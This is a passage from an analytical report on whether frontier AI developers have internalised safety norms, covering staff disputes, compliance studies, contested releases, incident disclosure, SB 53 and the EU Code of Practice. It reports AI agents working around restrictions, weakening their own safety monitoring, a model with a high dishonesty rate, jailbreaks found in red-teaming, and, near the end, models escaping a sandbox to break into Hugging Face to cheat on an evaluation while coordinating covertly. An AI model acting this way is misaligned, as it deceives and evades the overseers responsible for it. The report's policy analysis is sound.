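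OpenAI could have defended disbanding the team, for instance by arguing that it no longer needed one. Instead, it insisted that the team still existed, so it evidently expected people to disapprove of a frontier developer without one. By Jurkovich's standard, that expected disapproval is a sign of a norm, though the norm may be held more by journalists, legislators and future shareholders than by developers.

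The dispute attracted so much attention partly because OpenAI had reorganized its safety staff before. In May 2024, Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike left within hours of each other. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Fortune (2024) wrote that their exits, after several others that year, raised questions about whether the company's safety team was being hollowed out. OpenAI dissolved the team days later and moved its work into other research groups. In October 2024, Miles Brundage left, and OpenAI broke up the team he had led, which advised on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence.

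OpenAI's practice of assessing severe risks has so far passed the sponsor test, because it has continued through all these changes and the company has kept publishing safety reports with its launches. The teams have been much less stable. A team that stays together for years can develop its own standards, train its successors and learn which objections management will respect. Specialists whose reporting lines change every year or so have to re-establish their authority each time.

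### Loyalty to people outside the company

Professionals care about the opinion of peers who do not work for their employer. People in AI safety can easily find such peers because they often move between companies, research institutes, funders and government. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has thirteen writers and five outside advisers. Its notes record a new employer for six of these eighteen people. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. Michael Chen had left Oxford for the California Office of Emergency Services, where companies report serious incidents under SB 53. Two others had joined Coefficient Giving, a funder, and one had joined a research institute. Another of the writers, Sophie Williams, also co-wrote the analysis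 of Anthropic's policy above.

One report cannot show how common such moves are, and the people who write about AI policy are probably more mobile than the engineers who run the tests. But the example shows how a standard could spread without a professional body. Someone who helped to draft advice for regulators may expect the same quality of evidence after joining a company, and former colleagues will notice if that person starts to defend weaker evidence. However, experts who hope for a job at a developer have a reason to go easy on it, and a regulator who shares a company's assumptions may not notice what its reports omit.

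Publication is a good test of whether a company lets its staff keep these outside loyalties. Brundage complained that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish, and said he wanted to continue his work with fewer constraints (Fortune, 2024). Two months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, had told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He also thought the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what could be published.

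The conflict between employer and profession became much sharper in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, and believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

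Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports both sides' accounts in more detail. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the researchers wrote that safety staff "rely on close collaboration with outside experts", and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said that OpenAI's complaint against her concerned an executive's email, which the company had given her access to for recruiting, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct that went beyond contact with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three researchers' work and denied any retaliation. The company did not directly answer questions about which policies they had broken.

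No outside body has published a finding on who is right. Older professions also have confidentiality rules, and a doctor who shares a patient's records with a friend at another hospital cannot defend this as professional loyalty. If the researchers mishandled information in that sense, their dismissal is not evidence of OpenAI's attitude to safety. If they only did what close work with an evaluator requires, OpenAI punished them for acting as professionals. The effect on colleagues may be similar either way. Until staff know exactly why the three were dismissed, cautious people will speak less to outsiders, including those who could tell them that their tests are inadequate.

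In its memo, OpenAI also agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including placing independent auditors inside the company and keeping frontier models open to monitoring. OpenAI and the researchers therefore share much of the norm in Stimmer's sense, since they accept the same reasons for outside scrutiny. They disagree over who controls the information required for it.

Legal protection could settle some of this in favour of the employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents if they report a substantial danger to public safety from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would give little help to a researcher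 who confided in one. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) adds that late amendments narrowed the group of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law makes it safer for safety staff to report a grave danger to the government, but it does much less for the everyday exchange of doubts and methods through which professionals hold one another to a standard.

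### What the staff believe

Employees may hold a safety norm even when their jobs give them little power to enforce it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. The debates also covered whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

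These staff members disagree about the remedy, but nobody in the report argues that a company should release a model it cannot control. That fits the deliberation test quite well, since they are arguing about what the norm requires. Some also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. People do not usually worry that their superiors will do the unthinkable, so this fear suggests that staff see adherence to the norm as a choice their companies could still get wrong.

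Alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and two dozen sources, some outside the companies, cannot show how many of the thousands of staff agree. But the companies did not dispute the premise. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it may hold back even when doing so is against its own interests.

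### Does a risk officer reduce risk?

Banks had a comparable experience with risk officers. After Enron and other scandals in the early 2000s, new US rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act pressed companies to manage their risks better, and many banks appointed a chief risk officer in response. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines how those banks' holdings of derivatives changed. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a currency or a loan.

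They studied the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010, according to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell then worked. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds of derivative: over-the-counter options, swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. If these banks had simply traded more of everything, they would have used more of both.

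Pernell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is the risk officers' professional agenda. Risk managers had gained influence during the banking crises of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when nobody much feared disaster. To prove their worth, they began to promise the highest return for a given level of risk instead of the lowest risk. By the time banks promoted them, they saw the new derivatives as good tools for doing this. The second explanation, which the paper calls organizational licensing, is that trading desk managers policed their own behaviour less once their bank had an executive in charge of risk.

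Professional training shaped what these officers wanted, as Finnemore and Sikkink would expect, but it had taught them the wrong thing for the purpose. Compliance professionals more often err in the opposite direction. UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), an announcement of a talk on the same research, notes that they exaggerate the likelihood of government penalties and so enlarge their own role.

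Appointing a risk officer could have been a result of a bank's appetite for risk instead of its cause. The banks in the study chose whether and when to appoint one, and a bank that planned to expand into complicated derivatives had more reason to do so. Pernell acknowledges that Canada is also hard to explain, because many banks there appointed chief risk officers before the 2008 crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Their officers may have had a different agenda, or chief executives and investors may have restrained them.

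Other research on American banks points the opposite way. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed bank holding companies. In a later version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) found that between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year had lower tail risk (the risk of extreme losses) in the next. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it. The studies measure different things, since a bank can hold risky derivatives and still limit its worst losses. Together, they suggest that appointing a risk officer is poor evidence of caution, and that giving risk managers real strength and independence is better evidence.

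AI safety staff do not currently share the agenda of the banks' risk officers. The three researchers OpenAI fired had all publicly raised safety concerns or called for slower development in the weeks before. But the risk managers of the 1980s also began as a cautious profession, and they changed when caution stopped winning them influence. The first signs of a similar change at an AI company might be what its safety leaders are rewarded for and whether they describe their work as preventing harm or as helping products launch.

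Organizational licensing is a danger even if the safety staff remain as cautious as they are now. Engineers elsewhere in the company may look less hard for dangerous behaviour because they assume the preparedness specialists will catch it. Placing those specialists in other teams, as the Financial Times described, could reduce this effect, provided the specialists can still stop a release when their teammates object.

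## Whether testing and reporting have become routine

Finnemore and Sikkink's other route to a taken-for-granted norm is repetition. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so their staff have had many chances to form habits. If testing and reporting were now among them, each company would run the tests its framework promises for every major release and publish a system card describing them, without outsiders having to ask.

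### What the scoring studies measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The commitments covered matters such as public reporting, the security of model weights and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

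The companies averaged 53.3%, with scores from 83.3% for OpenAI down to 13.3% for Apple, which signed last. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, the high scores may partly reflect habits those companies had before they signed. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories hardly develop models, so the overall average probably understates how frontier developers perform.

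The results for single indicators are more informative than the averages.

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies (of 16) |
|---|---|
| It reports what its models can do | 16 |
| It reports uses for which its models are unsuitable | 15 |
| It shares information with other companies | 9 |
| It belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| It red-teams for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 |
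| It shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| It gives its trust and safety team real resources or authority | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, which is plausible because a list of capabilities also serves as advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for the full list of risks. The study counts only what companies disclose, so a company with a low score may have done work it didn't report. For example, eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights, where some secrecy is sensible.

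In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They did not score the developers' conduct. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. But a company that adopted the best practices found among its peers would reach 54%, three times the median, so most developers could promise much more than they do without devising new practices.

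The wording of companies' promises affects whether anyone can tell if they routinely keep them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company can hardly break a promise to consider something, and outsiders can't see whether it kept the promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better suited to improving risk management inside a company than to helping outsiders hold it to account.

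Neither study compares a company's conduct with its own framework. Cohere, for example, scored 43.4% on conduct and 8% on promises, but the two scores are based on different criteria, so they can't be used to judge how faithfully Cohere follows its framework. A developer could follow a weak framework fully, or violate an ambitious one while still doing more than its competitors.

A newer index, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), mixes the two kinds of evidence. It grades nine companies on their frameworks, governance, information sharing and several other areas, using evidence collected until 3 June 2026. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. According to Axios' *AI companies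 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI had dropped from fourth place to seventh. This drop does not necessarily mean that xAI tests less than it used to, because the grade also covers governance and preparations for severe failures.

The grades for information sharing are more direct evidence of habit. The Future of Life Institute gave three of the nine companies a B− or better and the other six a D+ or worse, so regular disclosure seems well established at a few developers and weak at the rest.

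Developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in system cards, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The contents of these cards are much less standardized. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found technical information in more than 90% of them, but many of the categories most important for safety appeared in fewer than half. It also reviewed documents from five leading developers and found large differences in scope and depth. For instance, OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety evaluations, while Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the finest detail on how the whole system behaved.

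Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their frameworks "remain limited". Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little of the necessary information, and no standard external audit exists. For now, the best evidence comes from individual releases where someone compared a company's actions with its promises, and three of these releases led to disputes.

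### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a rule that anyone could check against one number. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August 2025, made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of less than one in two on MASK. This public benchmark compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. The rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it. A model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass, so the rule was not demanding, but it made no exception for any type of model.

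Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a new coding model and did not mention the limit. xAI argued that the result was not a serious concern because it had built the model for agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs code over many steps, and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also pointed out that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, which was already on the market.

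The defence is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same card, where xAI explains that it ran most of its usual safety tests on the model because customers could use it as a general-purpose chat model. It left out the test for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users, although its framework lists that test alongside MASK. Leaving it out did not break a commitment, because the framework says only that xAI "may use" these tests.

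*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the rate was above the limit and that xAI had not directly acknowledged this. It also questioned how an analysis of the risk of losing control of an AI could exclude agentic coding. The objection is fair, since a dishonest agent that can change files and run programs seems more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was trying to violate its policy quietly (*XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, 2025).

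The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, gives a slightly different account. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that xAI justified the release on the grounds that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI's card contains no such argument and explains why the model was safe without mentioning the limit. The difference matters because a company that claims an exception to its rule accepts that it owes an explanation under that rule. Gallagher also reports an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the limit, for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, but this figure makes sense only as a rate of dishonesty.

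xAI's staff had run the test, and the company had published a figure that anyone could use against it. That looks like a working habit of testing and reporting. But the figure apparently had no effect on the release, as one would expect if the framework were decoupled from the decision. The habit has outlasted the rule in at least some form. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, describes a modified version of the MASK test, while the passages on loss of control in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), from June, refer to benchmarks without setting a numerical limit on dishonesty.

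### Google's Deep Think update

Google DeepMind's framework calls for evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", as quoted by Gallagher. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons longer before answering. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference may come from the longer reasoning rather than the update, but an improvement of this size still looks like the kind of change the clause was meant to cover.

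The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google said it had also done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. If so, people were using that model for a week before Google announced it, while the company relied on tests of an older one.

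Other documents make the inference plausible but don't prove it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls the model the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series. Swagath's trade press report, *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (2026), describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of Gemini 3.1 Pro. If that is right, Google's first answer was at best incomplete. However, the only account of Google's two answers comes from the campaign group that was questioning the company.

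Google may also have kept its rule. The clause Gallagher quotes requires an evaluation but does not mention publishing it, and Google says it carried out further evaluations. However, Google first implied that the earlier evaluations were enough and mentioned new ones only in its second answer, perhaps because the spokesperson had not known about them. During that week, users could not tell whether Google had tested the model privately or skipped the tests.

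### OpenAI's misalignment safeguards

The third dispute was about which safeguards OpenAI's framework requires for cybersecurity before the company deploys a model with High capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, listed security controls, safeguards against misuse by customers and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against misalignment. The post qualified the last item with the word "probably". Safeguards against misalignment should catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or otherwise works against them.

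On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran three sets of hacking tests and that testers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat part of its protection against misuse. Government institutes in the United States and Britain also had access to the model before release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but applied the safeguards against misuse because it could not rule this out.

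The testing found real weaknesses, including six complete universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to produce forbidden material across a whole range of requests. The British institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the six did not justify delaying the launch, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the problems afterwards. That may have been a reasonable judgement, but it shows that a company can routinely test its models and still release them before fixing the problems found.

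OpenAI's safeguards for its own use of the model were weaker. It had been monitoring internal use for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action in progress. The company conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment, which would formally account for its protections.

OpenAI argued that it did not need one. According to a note in the card, the company had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguously worded. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only when high cyber capability was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the model had completed the full testing and governance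 process. The spokesperson said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that expert judgements inside the company, including the Safety Advisory Group's, had confirmed this.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It argued that the company could not show the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The group also alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53, which OpenAI denied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, came to the same conclusion.

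OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support. The LessWrong post appeared ten months before the dispute, when nobody had a stake in the answer, and its "probably" suggests that even a careful reader found the framework somewhat unclear. The company's treatment of autonomy is harder to defend. OpenAI admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy and definitive evidence on cyber capability, yet it assumed the worst only about cyber capability and assumed that the model fell short on autonomy. The system card also reports that the American institute saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours of analysis. The institute's experts were directing that work, so this does not prove that the model could have done it alone, but it is a reason for caution.

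In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, some experts again doubted whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use (Fortune, 2026). The earlier disagreement had been only about the wording of a document.

### Excuses, silence and repairs

None of the three companies argued that developers should not have to test their models or follow their frameworks. Google and OpenAI both said they had followed their rules. In Towns and Rumelili's terms, OpenAI also tried to modify the norm by promising to write its preferred interpretation into future versions of its framework, while xAI came closer to ignoring the norm. The reaction test therefore gives somewhat better evidence of a norm at Google and OpenAI, which at least behaved as if they expected people to disapprove of a breach.

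It is less clear that other developers would have disapproved. The objections came from watchdogs, an advocacy group's lawyer, a commentator and a former employee. Neither Nolan nor Gallagher quotes a competitor criticizing any of these releases. A rival might stay silent because it does not care or because it expects to need the same leniency for its own next model. Either way, there is much better evidence that people who watch the industry accept the norm than that developers hold one another to it.

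All three disputes also ended with the answer that let the company release its model on time, as one would expect if a company were not really applying its rule. But three disputes are a poor sample. Watchdogs look for breaches and have no reason to write about a release that follows its framework. Bengio and colleagues describe several cases from 2025 in which developers could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI took the same precaution against misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex. So developers do sometimes choose the more cautious answer, at least when it means adding safeguards to a product they can still sell.

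OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face breach shows how hard it can be to judge a company's response to a safety failure. In August, as Fortune reported, the company called on California to make SB 53 stricter, although it had lobbied against the law the year before. This could be a sincere response to a frightening failure. One expert suggested that it might also hinder OpenAI's competitors. Asking for a stricter law is also an easy way to reassure regulators and investors.

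### Reporting incidents

Publishing an incident report promptly and voluntarily is better evidence of a reporting norm than publishing a system card, because a system card helps launch a product while an incident report usually brings only bad publicity.

Two leading developers have now published a good deal about their own models' misbehavior. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. On 9 October, Anthropic published its own investigation into unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is better evidence of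 concern than an apology would be, because Anthropic accepted less realistic tests as a result.

The people affected often learned of the incidents late. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". One of Anthropic's cases, from July, involved false information sent to a police website, and the police complained about a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

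A company may report an incident late because it was slow to notice it or because it knew and delayed telling anyone. Slow detection suggests poor monitoring. Slow notification suggests that the company still decides case by case whether to tell the people affected. If notification were routine, staff would know whom to contact and how soon, as they do in industries with fixed deadlines for reporting accidents. The police complaint covers both kinds of delay, so it does not show which was to blame.

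The timing of the disclosures also leaves their motive unclear. They followed the Hugging Face breach, when journalists and governments were already watching closely, and companies may have preferred to publish their own accounts before somebody else did. But OpenAI later volunteered awkward details. ABC News reported that on 20 October the company described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, and a company concerned only with its image would probably have waited until it had one.

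The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor guide to how careful it is. OpenAI's 19 cases could mean that its agents misbehave more than others, or that OpenAI looks harder for misbehavior and publishes more of what it finds. A developer that has reported none may have had no incidents, or may not have looked. Ranking companies by published incidents would give them a reason to stop reporting, and because the practice is so new, they might abandon it.

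## Codification in California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice

Frontier safety frameworks began as a voluntary practice. California has since codified them in law, and the European Union has done so in an officially recognised code. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

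A law like this can be evidence of a norm, because legislators often write down what the respectable members of an industry already do. It can also help create one. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that repetition may lead people to take a practice for granted, and a legal duty makes companies repeat it. But the law also gives every company a new motive for complying. Managers who used to ask whether a model was safe enough may come to ask only what the statute requires, in which case a legal minimum has replaced the norm. Outsiders can best tell these outcomes apart by looking at what companies do beyond their legal duties, so the exact extent of each duty matters.

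### How SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding

The law's coverage depends on computing power and revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers.

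SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company could choose very high thresholds and still comply with this part of the law.

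SB 53 makes the framework binding by imposing a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation on a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework." Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked little more than criticism. A developer may still change its framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

When the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card containing this information is enough, so developers could keep using the document they already produced. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It must report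 a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exception does not cover failing to follow the framework. This could matter in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI said it had misworded its own rule. An honest misreading might excuse the company's statements about its compliance but not the release itself.

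Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke the law with GPT-5.3-Codex can lead to a fine only if the attorney general acts on it. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders have little idea how many incidents companies have reported. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymized summaries of them every year, beginning in January 2027.

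### How the EU Code works

Companies can choose whether to sign the EU Code, but the AI Act's duties are binding either way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, which reduces paperwork and gives them more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

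The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to write a framework and give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for advanced AI, access to it. The chapter specifies more of the framework's content than California's law does. Signatories must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also define risk tiers and explain which ones they will accept.

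The company then sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model reaches the market. The report contains the test results and safeguards usually found in a system card, along with the company's reasons for releasing the model and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. SB 53 requires a summary of the results but no argument for the release. This difference matters for the deliberation test because a company that has to write down why a risk is acceptable leaves a record of how it decided, though the public may see only a summary of the report.

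The chapter also requires signatories to assign people within the company to oversee systemic risks, manage them, monitor how others manage them, and provide assurance that the arrangement works. Signatories must give these people adequate resources. These roles separate the people who manage a risk from those who check their work, which several of the companies' own frameworks did not clearly do, but they do not give the checkers a veto.

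Measure 8.3 goes further by obliging signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code lists signs of such a culture: leaders explain the framework to staff, employees can challenge decisions, incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and anonymous surveys find that people understand the framework and feel able to raise concerns. These are close to being official indicators of an internalized norm. It is doubtful that a requirement can create such a culture, since a company could run the survey and hold the training purely to satisfy the regulator. Still, the AI Office can request the survey results, which would be evidence that outsiders can't otherwise get. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would be an obvious first case to examine.

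| | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Public; the developer decides its standards | Goes to the AI Office; the Code prescribes much of the content |
| Report on each model | Public summary of risk assessments | Full report to the AI Office, with reasons for proceeding |
| Responsibility | The developer describes its governance | Separate roles for oversight, management, monitoring and assurance |
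| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |

The figures for the European fines come from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), and the fines apply under the AI Act whether or not a company has signed the Code. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million under the AI Act and $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, under SB 53. The Californian fine gives such a developer little reason to delay a valuable model, so compliance with SB 53 is somewhat better evidence of its own standards than compliance with the AI Act. However, a lawsuit by the state would also bring bad publicity and take up management time.

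### Who signed

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, according to the Commission's list. They include six of the twelve developers with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter and must meet its transparency and copyright duties by other means. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

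Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta was objecting to the Code and did not argue that developers should be free to skip safety tests. It has its own safety framework and remains subject to the Act.

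A signature is therefore weak evidence of what a company believes. Ranking developers by it would put xAI above Meta, although xAI had released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty. The French developer Mistral AI also signed, although as of December 2025 it had not published the framework it promised at the Seoul summit. Mistral may have signed because it expected simpler dealings with a regulator, which would fit the incentives explanation better than the idea of a settled norm.

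### A year of duties without fines

The EU's timetable created something like an experiment in compliance without enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that developers of the most advanced models had to comply from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026. During that year, the AI Office received information from the companies and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how to improve risk assessments. The Commission can now also demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

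If developers complied mainly out of fear of punishment, they would probably have been more careless during that year than after it. The three disputed releases discussed earlier, by xAI, Google and OpenAI, all fall within that year, and all three companies have signed the safety chapter. But SB 53 was already in force when Google and OpenAI made their releases in February 2026, so those two companies could already face legal penalties. There are also only a few months of enforcement to compare with that year, so the comparison will be more informative after another year of releases.

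The EU's AI Office has become more demanding since August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

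### The breach that SB 53 did not cover

Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had worked together, without human involvement, by leaving each other messages on message boards.

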